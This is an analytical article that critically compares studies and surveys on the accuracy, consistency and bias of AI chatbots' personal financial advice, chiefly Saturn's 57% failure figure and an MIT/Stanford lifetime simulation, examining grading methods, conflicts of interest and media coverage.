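The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI and that 19% had lost $100 or more by doing so, but it isn't clear whether the 19% is a share of all respondents or only of those who acted. If it is a share of all respondents, about 380 of the 400 people who acted on the advice lost that much, which is hard to believe. If it is a share of those who acted, it represents about 76 people, or less than 4% of the sample. The same survey found that 22% used AI for advice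 on buying shares, more than the 20% who had reportedly acted on any financial advice, so the questions probably differed in wording or period.

The headline of the CFP Board's notice of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, applies the figure to people who took AI advice, but the summary below it applies the figure to all Americans. The notice then recommends hiring a certified financial planner.

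Neither version is an error rate, and nor are the results of Intuit's survey. Pearl told reporters that respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and the survey didn't ask how they had lost the money. Someone who paid £8,000 too much tax after a chatbot left out the higher band might never find out, and so wouldn't report it. The survey also didn't measure how many pieces of advice people followed or how much they gained from the advice that wasn't bad. Hiring a pollster can make the sample more representative, but it doesn't solve these problems.

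Pearl also makes a direct claim about accuracy. FA Magazine reports, on the company's word, that its output is 55% more accurate than generative AI alone in professional services. The article gives no method, and the figure could mean at least two things:

- **More right answers.** If Pearl gives 55% more right answers than AI alone, then AI alone can be right at most 65% of the time, because 1.55 × 65% is already slightly over 100%.
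- **Fewer errors.** If Pearl makes 55% fewer errors, it could raise accuracy from 90% to 95.5%.

The company's earlier figure was lower. In Pearl's *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI*, a press release from February 2025, its chief executive called the service "22% more helpful" than other chatbots, while the company description claimed "accuracy rates 22% higher". Helpfulness and accuracy are different qualities, and it would be a coincidence if the service were exactly 22% better on both. The later increase to 55% could reflect a better product, harder questions or a new way of measuring, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

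Comparing AI alone with AI checked by an expert is still worthwhile. To support the 55% figure, Pearl would need to publish the questions and both sets of answers, with scores from experts outside its network who didn't know which answers an expert had checked.

Pearl (2026) has since published a ranking of AI models that comes closer to this standard. Every model received the same prompt, and a five-point rubric covered correctness, completeness, prioritisation and professional judgement. The company kept the questions away from model developers. Pearl reports that more reasoning sometimes led to worse answers, but outsiders would need at least a sample of the questions and grades to check this.

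### The tests compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the published account doesn't give the detail, though the company may have recorded it. No public account of the tests critical of chatbots reports how human advisers would have done on the same questions.

| Test | Question set | Grading | What readers can check | Publisher's interest | What it does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in the Web, in Vitali | 99 distinct questions, chosen by the site | One contributor, checked by a co-founder | Every question, verdict and comment | Compares brokers | Lets readers recount the results under another rule |
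| Investing Insiders | 100, full list not stated | Graders not stated | Totals and a few examples | Publishes investing guidance | Names specific outdated facts and asked for UK figures |
| EncorEstate Plans | 46 common client questions | Own support team, A to F | Summary, with the full study by email | Sells software to advisers | Uses real clients' questions and reports missing answers |
| 5W and Haute Wealth | Three printed, total not stated | 5W, letter grades | Grades and composite answers | Sell AI visibility services and wealth planning | Discloses prices and roles, and cites the tax law |
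| SuperInvesting, in Gulati and colleagues | 71 or "95+", on Indian shares | Graders not stated | Supplement with questions, rubrics and answers | Link to the product not stated | Scores each quality separately and repeats some questions |
| Pearl's survey, in FA Magazine | No test questions, 2,000 people surveyed | Respondents judged their own losses | Percentages, some with unclear bases | Sells answers checked by experts | Used an outside pollster and a large sample |

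## What does Saturn's finding that chatbots are wrong 57% of the time show?

Saturn failed any answer that missed a single required point, so its 57% covers incomplete answers as well as false ones. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) tested 18 models five times on each of 121 questions about subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, for a total of 10,890 answers. Saturn left one model out of the average because it had been retired, so the 57% describes 17 models and 10,285 answers. That exclusion is reasonable, and including the model would have moved the average by little more than three points at most.

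### Results by model

Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, which stays close to Saturn's press release, and Randall, writing for InvestmentNews, give these failure rates between them:

| Model or group | Tier | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Free | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | 73% | Not stated |
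| Grok 4.5 | Not stated | 59% | Not stated |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | Not stated | 58% | Not stated |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna (max) | Free | 56% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | Paid | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not stated | Not stated | 99% |
| Free models, average | Free | 63% | 93% |
| Paid models, average | Paid | 49% | Not stated |
| All 17 models, average | Both | 57% | 88% |

The best and worst models both come from Anthropic, and their scores are 43 points apart, so how often Claude gets money questions wrong depends heavily on which Claude model a person uses. With 121 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points, even though the questions were repeated. The gap between Opus and Haiku is far too large to be chance, but the test can't show whether Grok or ChatGPT is more accurate.

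The two ChatGPT figures come from different articles. Actuarial Post gives 58% for "ChatGPT 5.6 Luna" and Randall gives 56% for "ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max)". These may be two reasoning settings of one model, in which case both figures could be right.

The headline also depends on how many free models Saturn included. The free models failed 63% of the time and the paid ones 49%, so an average of 57% implies about ten free models and seven paid ones. With that split, the paid models must have failed a little over 80% of the hard questions, so paying helped less on the hardest questions. None of these figures accounts for how many people use each model.

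### What counted as a failure

According to Randall, Saturn used all-pass grading, so an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

Saturn also sorted the failures by type, which is the most useful thing it did. Randall gives four of the categories as shares of all failures. Multiplying each by 57% gives its share of all answers:

| Result | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
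|---|---|---|
| Passed | – | 43% |
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Failed for other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6% |

Incomplete answers, which had one of the two kinds of omission, make up 55.5% of the "wrong" answers and about 32% of all answers.

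The number of false answers is harder to work out. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance account for just under 5% of answers. Randall doesn't break down the last row of the table, but Actuarial Post mentions calculation errors, missing risk warnings and upcoming tax changes that the models left out, so the row probably contains both false statements and further omissions. By Saturn's own sorting, then, between about 5% and 25% of answers failed because they were false, with the upper figure counting every answer in that row as false.

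This range assumes that Saturn put each failed answer in one category and that the answers it called incomplete were otherwise correct. If Saturn recorded only one fault for answers that had several, some of the incomplete answers may also contain false statements.

A failure rate of 25% would still be serious, as would the 3.5% of answers (about one in 29) that contained an invented rule. Omissions can also do as much harm as false statements, as in the reply about the £80,000 pension pot. Saturn found that failed answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as good ones, so a user would have had little warning that anything was missing.

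The seriousness of the 57% failure rate depends on whether the missing points were essential. If Saturn required only what a saver needs to avoid a loss, the rate is alarming. If it also required points that a careful adviser would like to see but could leave for later, many of the failures are harmless. Randall describes Haiku's failures as "wrong or substantially incomplete", which suggests that the missing points were essential, but we would need to see the rubrics to be sure.

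### Easy and hard questions

The models passed 54% of the time on Saturn's easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. They passed 12% of the time on the hard ones, which Randall describes as multi-part scenarios with interacting tax rules and precise figures. Without marking any answer differently, Saturn could have reported a failure rate of 46% by using only the easiest questions, 88% by using only hard ones, or 67% by using an even split of the two.

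Saturn doesn't appear to have filled its test with hard questions. Its web page and the press accounts don't give the number of questions at each difficulty level, but if the easiest questions had the highest pass rate, at most about 26% of the set, or some 32 questions, can have been hard. With more than that, the average pass rate would have fallen below 43%. The 57% error rate is thus much closer to the easy end of the range than to the hard end. Whether a quarter is too many hard questions depends on what people ask chatbots.

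The same limit applies to the most dramatic figure, that Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 99% of the time on hard questions. There were at most 32 such questions, each run five times, so each model gave only one or two passing answers out of 160 or fewer. This is a dreadful result, but it rests on a small number of scenarios.

The result on easy questions is more puzzling. Several general models passed Goodfin's mock exam for financial analysts, yet the models in Saturn's test failed 46% of literacy questions without arithmetic. They may know less about British rules, or they may fail because open-ended questions have long rubrics. "How does a pension work?" is easy to answer, but an answer could leave out many things. The large share of omissions among the failures makes the second explanation more likely, though the published breakdown isn't split by difficulty.

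Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, had trouble with questions that weren't hard. It failed 39% of all the questions and 67% of the hard ones. If 26% of the questions were hard, it must have failed about 29% of the rest, and if fewer were hard, it failed a larger share of the rest.

### The costliest errors

In the example that made most headlines, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the British tax authority. The press accounts don't identify the rule or print the question, so readers can't check that figure. They also can't tell whether Haiku made the mistake in all five runs or only one. Haiku is the worst model in the test, and Opus may have answered the same question correctly.

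Actuarial Post describes three other errors:

- **Student loans.** Claude invented a rule that a graduate who moves abroad can stop repayments. Someone who believed this could end up with higher monthly repayments.
- **Mortgages.** A Gemini model told a borrower that a payment holiday would not damage their credit score, when it could.
- **Debt.** Models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first, ahead of priority bills such as rent and council tax. That could lead to eviction, a visit from bailiffs or legal action.

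The student loan and mortgage errors are false statements. The account gives the company's model family for each error but not the version. The version matters because one Claude model fails twice as often as another.

How serious the mistake in the debt example is depends on what the question said. Paying off the debt with the highest interest first is standard advice for someone who owes money on three credit cards and is up to date with the rent, but it is dangerous for someone with rent arrears. If the question mentioned arrears, the models made a serious mistake. If it only asked which debts to pay first, their mistake was failing to check for arrears or warn about them. Saturn was right to test this in either case, because people in debt may not know which unpaid bills could make them lose their home.

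The press release also warned that errors could cost "tens of thousands of pounds". The only amount the press accounts give for a particular error is £17,500. A count of the answers that could have cost someone more than, say, £1,000 would have been more informative than either figure, and Saturn could still produce one from the answers it has.

### From the press release to the headlines

Saturn's release described the failures as "wrong answers" and "mistakes", and explained further down that an answer also failed if it missed key points or left out important warnings. News coverage repeated the first description more often than the second. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) used "inaccurate" in its headline and "wrong answers" in its opening sentence. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* included the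 claim that chatbots "get most financial questions wrong". Randall's headline also used "wrong", but his first sentence used the more accurate "incorrect or incomplete".

Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026), a French report, also called the answers wrong or incomplete. But it presented 88% as the upper limit for complex questions, when it was the average. Actuarial Post wrote that Saturn had put over 10,000 questions to the models, but there were 121 questions and over 10,000 answers.

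Chen (2026) wrote in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that Haiku "nearly cost one pension holder £17,500", but the accounts of the test describe questions put to models, not a real saver who almost lost the money. Chen also called the findings "independently corroborated by over a dozen other outlets", but repeating a company's figures doesn't corroborate them.

The same article presents Saturn's examples as part of the evidence behind an FCA statement on 19 October 2026. Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data officer, asked AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial guidance. But Chen also describes the statement as part of the FCA's response to the Mills Review, published in July, two months before Saturn's report. The FCA did not extend its remit to general-purpose chatbots.

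Chinese and Arabic outlets covered the test, as did the British trade press. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese article whose title says that even the strongest model failed, took its figures from the Financial Times. *غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»* (شبلي, 2026), an Arabic article in the Financial Times section of the newspaper Al Bayan, seems to have done the same. Both report that Saturn repeated questions "up to" five times, whereas Randall and Actuarial Post report five runs of every question. If some questions had fewer runs, the total would be below 10,890, though still above 10,000.

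Both also quote Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment platform AJ Bell and the only outside expert in the coverage. She had heard from advisers whose clients had acted, or were about to act, on strange suggestions from AI. She thinks people who need substantial help should see a professional, but that chatbots are useful for budgeting and simple research. Her comments don't assess Saturn's method, and AJ Bell has its own interest in where people take their investment questions.

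Neither these two articles nor Randall's and Chen's include a reply from an AI company. OpenAI's web search objection to the Which? test might apply here too.

### What Saturn had to gain

Randall says Saturn serves more than 750 advice firms and 6,500 advisers. In Saturn's *The State of AI in Advice*, written when the company had 650 client firms, its founders said they aimed to expand access to "high-quality, human led advice". Nazir reports in *Saturn raises £11.3m as it eyes adviser cost to serve benefits* that the company raised £11.3m from investors and pledged to cut advisers' cost of serving clients by 90%.

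Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that Saturn would launch a product called Project OS in September, the same month it published the test. The product is meant to make advice cheap enough for firms to take on smaller clients. Those are the people most likely to ask a chatbot because an adviser costs too much, so general chatbots compete directly for the customers Project OS is supposed to bring in.

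Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, used the results to argue that the FCA should regulate AI to protect consumers. On the page for the report, Saturn asks whether moving away from "excessive regulation" and towards guardrails on language models would narrow the advice gap faster. These positions are compatible, since lighter rules for advice firms and tighter ones for chatbots would both help Saturn's customers. Both changes might also be good for the public, but readers should know that the company recommending them would benefit.

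Saturn also sponsored a study by the consultancy The Lang Cat, which appeared in October. Professional Adviser's *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence* (2026) reports the study's estimate that 382,000 British adults without an adviser had used AI to help make decisions about a total of £47.4 billion, or about £124,000 each. Saturn has therefore paid for evidence on both how often chatbots are wrong and how much money is at stake.

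Several of Saturn's choices favoured a high failure rate. It used an all-pass rule, included more free models than paid ones, and called every failure a mistake. Other choices worked against its interest. It tested a leading paid model with reasoning switched on, dropped a retired model from the average, limited hard questions to at most a quarter of the set, and led with 57% when it could have led with 88%. It also released the breakdown that lets outsiders show that most of the failures were omissions.

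### What outsiders can check

Saturn offers the full report to anyone who enters a name, an email address and a company, and so also collects a list of possible customers. The web page has a short summary but no questions, rubrics or answers. The page and the press accounts together contain only some of what a reader needs to know.

| Question | What the public accounts establish |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Saturn's "Domain team" |
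| Who wrote the questions, and from what source? | Not stated |
| Who graded the answers? | Not stated, nor whether a model did the grading |
| How many points did each rubric have? | Not stated |
| Under which configuration? | Model names, tiers and some reasoning settings, but not web access, instructions or dates |
| How consistent were the models? | Five runs of each question, with no results by question |
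| Did human advisers answer the same questions? | No score reported |
| Did Saturn's own product? | No score reported |

The full report may fill some of these gaps, the most important of which is who or what graded the answers. At five minutes per answer, one person would need more than 900 hours to mark 10,890 answers, or about half a year of full-time work. Saturn may therefore have used an AI model as the grader, and a slightly too strict one could have added several percentage points to the failure rate.

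The test still compares well with other companies' tests. It has more questions than those by Which?, EncorEstate Plans or Investing in the Web, names the models, and covers free and paid versions. Saturn ran each question five times, so it could also report how consistent each model was. The newer models generally did better than the older ones, so the 57% will go out of date, but Saturn could reuse the questions to measure the change.

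The lack of a baseline is a bigger weakness. Saturn's *Financial advice* page has promoted its own model, CoPlanner AI, as a way "to ensure accuracy, quality and compliance". Asking it the same 121 questions would have tested that claim, although a tool for advisers isn't built to answer the public directly. Saturn also has thousands of advisers as customers. Grading written answers from even 20 of them, blind and on the same rubrics, would have shown whether professionals meet every point much more often than 43% of the time. Without that comparison, the 57% figure doesn't establish that a saver would get a more complete answer from a person, or that someone who can't afford an adviser would be better off asking nobody.

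## Why do other studies find the advice good?

Saturn's test does not show whether people would do better with a chatbot's advice than without it. Choukhmane and colleagues, the economists at MIT and Stanford, addressed that question by simulating people who follow the advice for their whole adult lives. They found that most people would save and invest more sensibly than they do now, although the advice failed badly in some situations, such as after losing a job.

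### A lifetime of following the advice

The economists first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. They dropped 48 people whose responses failed a check for AI-written text or missed the topic, leaving 952 sets of messages.

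They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. These people get pay rises, change jobs, sometimes become unemployed, pay American taxes and receive benefits. They can hold their savings in safe assets such as cash and bonds, in diversified share funds, in individual companies' shares, or in other risky assets such as gold and crypto. Share funds earn 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets on average, but their returns vary a lot.

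Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation picks the messages of a real respondent whose age, income and employment status are similar to the simulated person's.
2. It replaces the respondent's age and dollar amounts with the simulated person's.
3. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, replies in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, translates the reply into amounts to spend and to put into each kind of asset.
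5. The simulation draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and the next year begins.

In the paper's example, a 26-year-old earns $62,223 after tax and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15–25% of gross pay, and moving $300–600 a month into an account called "FUN". GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for share funds and $5,400 for safe assets.

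The translation isn't quite faithful. The $12,445 is 20% of pay after tax, whereas 20% of gross pay would be $13,762. The $5,400 equals a year of the $450 a month that GPT-5.2 allotted as fun money for the person to spend. It is also within $5 of what the person needs to complete an emergency fund of four and a half months' pay, so the match with the fun money may be a coincidence. Errors like these probably don't explain the results, because lifetime spending and investments were very similar when the economists asked GPT-5.2 directly for dollar amounts.

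### What the advice improved

Choukhmane and colleagues compared their respondents' actual finances with two versions of the advice. In one, each respondent spends a year following the reply to their own messages. The other is the lifetime simulation.

| Measure | What respondents do now | One year of advice | A lifetime of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who own any shares | About two thirds | 5–10 points higher | Nearly everyone |
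| Average percentage of savings in shares | About 30% | About 5 points higher | Up to 40 points higher |
| People with under $10,000 saved | More than 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

The one-year figures are the fairer comparison, because they concern the same people with the same money. The lifetime figures are much more dramatic, partly because the simulated people follow every recommendation for decades and partly because their lives are simpler. They can't borrow, and the simulation leaves out housing and insurance. A real 50-year-old with good habits might have only $5,000 because of an expensive divorce. To isolate the effect of the advice over a lifetime, the economists would also have to simulate the same people with the respondents' present habits.

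*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, uses the dramatic version of the comparison, contrasting simulated users, many of whom retired with more than $1 million, with the real respondents, around 40% of whom had less than $10,000. It also quotes de Silva's view that AI is better than "talking to friends and family or doing simple internet searches". The study didn't test either alternative, though his view may well be true.

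The advice was sensible in other ways too. GPT-5.2 put nearly all of the risky investments into diversified funds, and when a message mentioned financial hardship, it recommended a savings rate about 10 percentage points lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave much the same advice.

### Where the advice fell short

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and following the advice, they cut their spending by about the same proportion, even if they had plenty of savings. Under life-cycle theory, the economic theory that the study uses as its standard, people should use savings to keep their spending fairly steady. Simulated people who were out of work in their fifties had $1.2 million on average, but they spent only about $25,000 a year when following GPT-5.2's advice, while those of the same age with jobs spent about $55,000.

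The advice also had retired people spend too little by the theory's standard. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the economists' model withdraws so little.

The advice also neglected rebalancing, which means restoring the intended mix of investments after prices change. Suppose a saver wants 60% in shares and has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 30%, they make up 66% of the total, and the saver would need to sell some to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2's advice was mostly about where to put new savings, and it left existing investments unchanged. Earlier research cited in the paper found that real households reverse about half of the change in their mix caused by price movements, so the advice on rebalancing was worse than what people already do.

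Better prompts solved some of these problems. When Choukhmane and colleagues used their structured prompt, which gave full details and told GPT-5.2 to act as a trained adviser, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. In the March version of the paper, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped from 98% to 9%. Rebalancing didn't improve at all, even though the prompt asked specifically about moving money between accounts.

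### Whose prompts led to more wealth

The economists also ran the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in each run, so any difference in wealth came from the messages and the replies to them.

| Whose messages led to less wealth | Average gap at age 60 | 95% confidence interval for the percentage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
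| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | $46,000 (4.1%) | 1.3–7.0% | Less in shares |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) | 2.4–9.0% | Lower saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) | 0.9–7.3% | Less in shares |

The intervals use the standard errors in the March version, which reported the same gaps. The dollar figures for literacy and gender are less certain than the percentages, and the intervals for those dollar figures just include zero. The "low literacy" group is broader than its name suggests, because it contains 598 of the 952 respondents.

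To find the cause of the gender gap, the economists took the 83% of message sets that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". GPT-5.2 recommended putting 1.5 percentage points less in share funds that year when the messages were written by women and labelled female than when they were written by men and labelled male. The content of the messages accounted for 0.96 points of this gap and the label for 0.54. In a similar experiment with race, the labels made almost no difference.

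*AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey from MIT's business school, applies this two-thirds split to the gap in wealth. But the experiment measured only one year's recommendation, and the paper on the experiment warns against comparing that with the lifetime gap. Vereckey also gives the gap for women as roughly $50,000 instead of $60,000.

Less wealth doesn't always mean worse advice. Shares do better than safe assets on average in the simulation, so messages that lead to more shares will usually lead to more wealth and more risk. A woman who asks for safe investments and gets them may have received the right advice. The effect of the label is harder to defend because everything else in the message is identical, although Choukhmane told Vereckey that differences in life expectancy and income risk could justify some differences in the advice.

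### How far to trust the simulation

The study judges advice by economic theory, using a model that two of its four economists had published in an earlier version. The theory's broad principles are widely accepted: hold diversified shares, reduce them later in life and keep some savings for emergencies. The main finding rests on these principles. The model's precise recommendations are more debatable because they depend on assumptions, such as those about how shares will perform and whether people want to leave an inheritance. A retired person who wants to leave an inheritance, or who fears a large bill for care, has good reason to withdraw less than the model recommends.

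The theory can also imply a riskier portfolio than a cautious adviser would recommend. In the economists' model, employed people in their thirties hold 97% of their savings in shares on average, compared with 69% under GPT-5.2's advice. I would not count that gap as an error by the chatbot, and the economists explain that more realistic assumptions about pay and the cost of investing can justify holding fewer shares when young.

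The economic model reproduces the amount of saving that GPT-5.2 recommended only if people value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's, which would make them unusually patient. The economists suggest that the high target may partly make up for people's tendency to save less than an adviser tells them to. If so, the advice could be too strict for someone who follows it exactly but about right for everyone else.

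The simulated people follow the advice exactly, but real people may not. In the FCA's survey, at most a quarter of people who used AI to shop for a financial product followed its suggestion. People may also follow only the parts they like. Someone who buys the recommended shares but skips the emergency fund could end up selling at a loss after losing a job. Choukhmane and colleagues say that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

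The assumption most relevant to the conflict with Saturn is that whether the advice gets its facts right makes no difference to the result. GPT-5 Mini is instructed to record how much money goes into shares or cash, but not which type of account holds it, so advice to use the wrong retirement account does no harm in the simulation. Debt repayments count as ordinary spending, so a simulated person gains nothing by paying off an expensive credit card. If a reply recommends saving more than the person has, GPT-5 Mini scales the amounts down until they fit. Grok's faulty sum of rent and utilities would probably not have affected the result, because GPT-5 Mini is instructed to recalculate budget totals.

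The simulation also doesn't check facts about financial products. GPT-5.2 mentioned high-yield savings accounts in 59% of its replies, and some replies named particular funds. In the simulation, all safe assets earn the same 2% after inflation, even if a chatbot recommends an account that doesn't exist.

### Do chatbots give everyone the same advice?

Two other academic studies from 2026 measured whether chatbots agree with one another and treat people alike. In August 2025, Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of the University of Georgia and Gianni Nicolini of Tor Vergata in Rome tested the free versions of seven chatbots. They described three households and asked how much each should keep for emergencies, withdraw in retirement or put into different investments. They then changed only the race or gender of the person in the prompt.

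Quartz reports that chatbots recommended emergency funds ranging from $19,500 to $37,500 for a family with one earner on $100,000, two children and no mortgage. Both figures could come from the same rule of thumb, since advisers commonly recommend saving three to six months' spending. If the family spends about $6,400 a month, that is roughly $19,000 to $38,000. A rubric that allowed the whole range would pass every chatbot.

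Some chatbots did give different advice to different groups. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), a University of Georgia article, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone. Quartz reports that when asked how to invest $300,000, DeepSeek put 75% into bonds for an African American man and 30% for a white man or woman.

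The investor in that question had a low tolerance for risk, so 75% in bonds may have suited the description better than 30%. Unequal treatment is a fault whichever figure is better, but we can't tell from the comparison who got the worse advice. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same messages five times, the recommended percentage in shares typically varied by 6.5 points. Neither Quartz nor Peat says how many times the Georgia and Rome team repeated each prompt.

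The two articles also disagree about what the chatbots recommended for retirement. Peat writes that all seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year for everyone, while Quartz writes that two suggested 5% for some people. Either way, most answers matched traditional planning advice.

The study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, which belongs to the Financial Planning Association, a professional body for American planners. The association's members compete with chatbots, and the researchers recommend seeing a professional. But they also concluded that the advice was sound overall and "wasn't necessarily incorrect", in Peat's words, although the publisher had more to gain from a negative finding.

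In May 2026, researchers at Bond University in Australia ran a much larger experiment for *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026). They wrote 1,000 profiles of invented investors, with details such as age, income, goal and tolerance for risk. They gave every profile five times to each of three models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each time, the model chose one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares.

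Each model's choices were consistent. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of profiles got the same portfolio all five times, and no profile got both the safest and the riskiest. The wide gaps between the portfolios help explain this, since a model whose own figure drifted from 58% to 64% would still choose the middle portfolio each time.

The models agreed less with one another. For 72.9% of profiles, all three usually chose the same portfolio. In most of the disagreements, Claude chose the middle portfolio and the others chose the safest. Claude chose riskier portfolios for investors saving for a child's education than for those saving for retirement, while the other two models chose safer ones. If every investor had exactly one right portfolio, at least one model's usual choice would be wrong for each of the remaining 27.1% of profiles. All three could also be wrong about some of the profiles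 they agreed on.

Tolerance for risk and the number of years until the investor needs the money had by far the largest effects, as they should. Gender and race had small effects in some models:

- **Claude** chose somewhat riskier portfolios for women than for identical men.
- **Gemini** chose slightly safer portfolios for investors who weren't white. For one borderline investor, the estimated chance of the riskiest portfolio was 37% if he was white and 27–29% if he wasn't.
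- **ChatGPT** showed no detectable effect of either.

The Bond researchers chose that investor because small effects show up most clearly in a borderline case. They couldn't establish that Gemini treats race differently from the other models. Their result for ChatGPT doesn't contradict the label effect that Choukhmane and colleagues found, because a shift of half a percentage point would rarely move anyone between portfolios that are 30 points apart.

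Neither study measured whether the advice was correct. A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice, such as to put all their savings into one company's shares, would still be consistent and treat every group alike.

### Passing an exam for financial analysts

Two results in one PLANADVISER article seem to conflict. Chatbots did badly on EncorEstate Plans' questions about estate planning, but several models passed Goodfin's mock version of the final exam for chartered financial analysts (CFAs). The CFA exams are a demanding test of investment analysis, and passing one is good evidence that a model knows the principles of finance. This fits de Silva's comment to Blumberg that AI "does very well on general principles".

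An exam question supplies the facts a candidate needs, whereas a saver asking for advice may leave out important ones. The CFA syllabus is also designed for professional investment managers. It has little to do with whether a tenant in arrears should pay the rent before the credit card, or with this year's British pension allowances.

The scoring also differs. Exam candidates pass on their total marks, so they can get many points wrong and still qualify. A model that meets 90% of the points on a rubric would do very well in an exam marked that way, but it could still fail most answers under an all-pass rule, where missing one point fails the whole answer. Headlines could therefore describe the same chatbot as passing professional exams or as usually wrong.

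### Why the results differ from Saturn's

| | Saturn | Choukhmane and colleagues | Georgia and Rome, in Quartz | *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* | CFA exam, in PLANADVISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meaning of accuracy** | True and complete | Good for a person's finances | None: measures agreement and equal treatment | None: measures agreement and equal treatment | Correct exam answers |
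| **Questions** | 121, including hard tax scenarios | 952 people's requests about saving and investing | Three households | 1,000 investor profiles | Mock final exam |
| **Scoring** | One missing point fails an answer | Simulation judged by economic theory | Differences between recommendations | Differences between chosen portfolios | Total marks |
| **Models** | 17, free and paid | GPT-5.2, with two others as checks | Seven free chatbots | Three leading models | 23 models |
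| **Country** | UK | US | US | US | Not tied to one country |
| **Baseline** | None | What people do now | None | None | Pass mark for people |

The age of the models probably doesn't explain the conflict. Saturn tested ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, which failed more than half of Saturn's questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, gave advice about as good as GPT-5.2's in the economists' simulation. Luna and Terra are different models, but a difference in quality seems unlikely to explain such different conclusions.

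Part of the difference in results comes from the questions. Saturn included complicated problems about British tax, while the economists' respondents asked for general help with saving and investing. But the models failed nearly half of Saturn's easiest questions, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

The scoring method probably matters more. GPT-5.2 had to advise on both spending and investing in at most 200 words, and it would be hard to fit every figure, warning and deadline that a long rubric requires into a reply that short. It could still tell someone to build up savings and buy a diversified fund, and little else raises the score in the simulation.

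A chatbot might tell the 58-year-old who is about to withdraw the whole £80,000 pension pot: "Don't take it all at once. A quarter is tax-free, but the rest counts as income, and a large withdrawal would push you into a higher tax band. Take it in three equal parts over three tax years." Following this advice would save nearly £8,000 in tax. But the reply leaves out the limit on later contributions and any question about what the money is for, so it meets only three of the rubric's five points. It scores 60% with partial credit but fails under an all-pass rule.

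Whether the reply helps also depends on what the saver would have done without it. The same reply could harm a saver who had planned to leave the pot alone, because it would lead to £12,000 of tax that they might have postponed or partly avoided. A careful adviser would have asked about the plan first. The reply therefore fails under a rule like Saturn's, although it clearly helps one saver and may hurt another.

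An answer can also pass a strict rubric and do badly in the simulation. A chatbot might explain a saver's options accurately, include every warning, and leave the choice to the saver. That is good guidance, but if it doesn't give an amount to save or spend, GPT-5 Mini is instructed to assume that the person spends all of their income.

The chatbots gave much the same answer about the 4% withdrawal rule in both studies, but the studies rated it differently because they used different standards. The Georgia and Rome researchers treated the rule as sound because it matches traditional planning advice, while the MIT and Stanford economists counted it as a fault because it leaves too much money unspent.

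### Which disagreements are real

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The same chatbot can be both "wrong 57% of the time" and "better than what most people do now", as the pension reply shows. It could also pass the CFA exam. The differences between chatbots in the Georgia, Rome and Bond studies don't support either side, since two reasonable advisers could also differ.

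It's still unknown how often answers that fail a rubric also leave people worse off. Suppose that 57% of a set of answers failed and 80% of the same answers improved people's finances. (The 80% is invented, because the economists didn't score individual answers this way.) At least 37% of the answers would then have both failed and improved people's finances, because the two percentages add up to 137%. But answers that were both faulty and harmful could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of the total.

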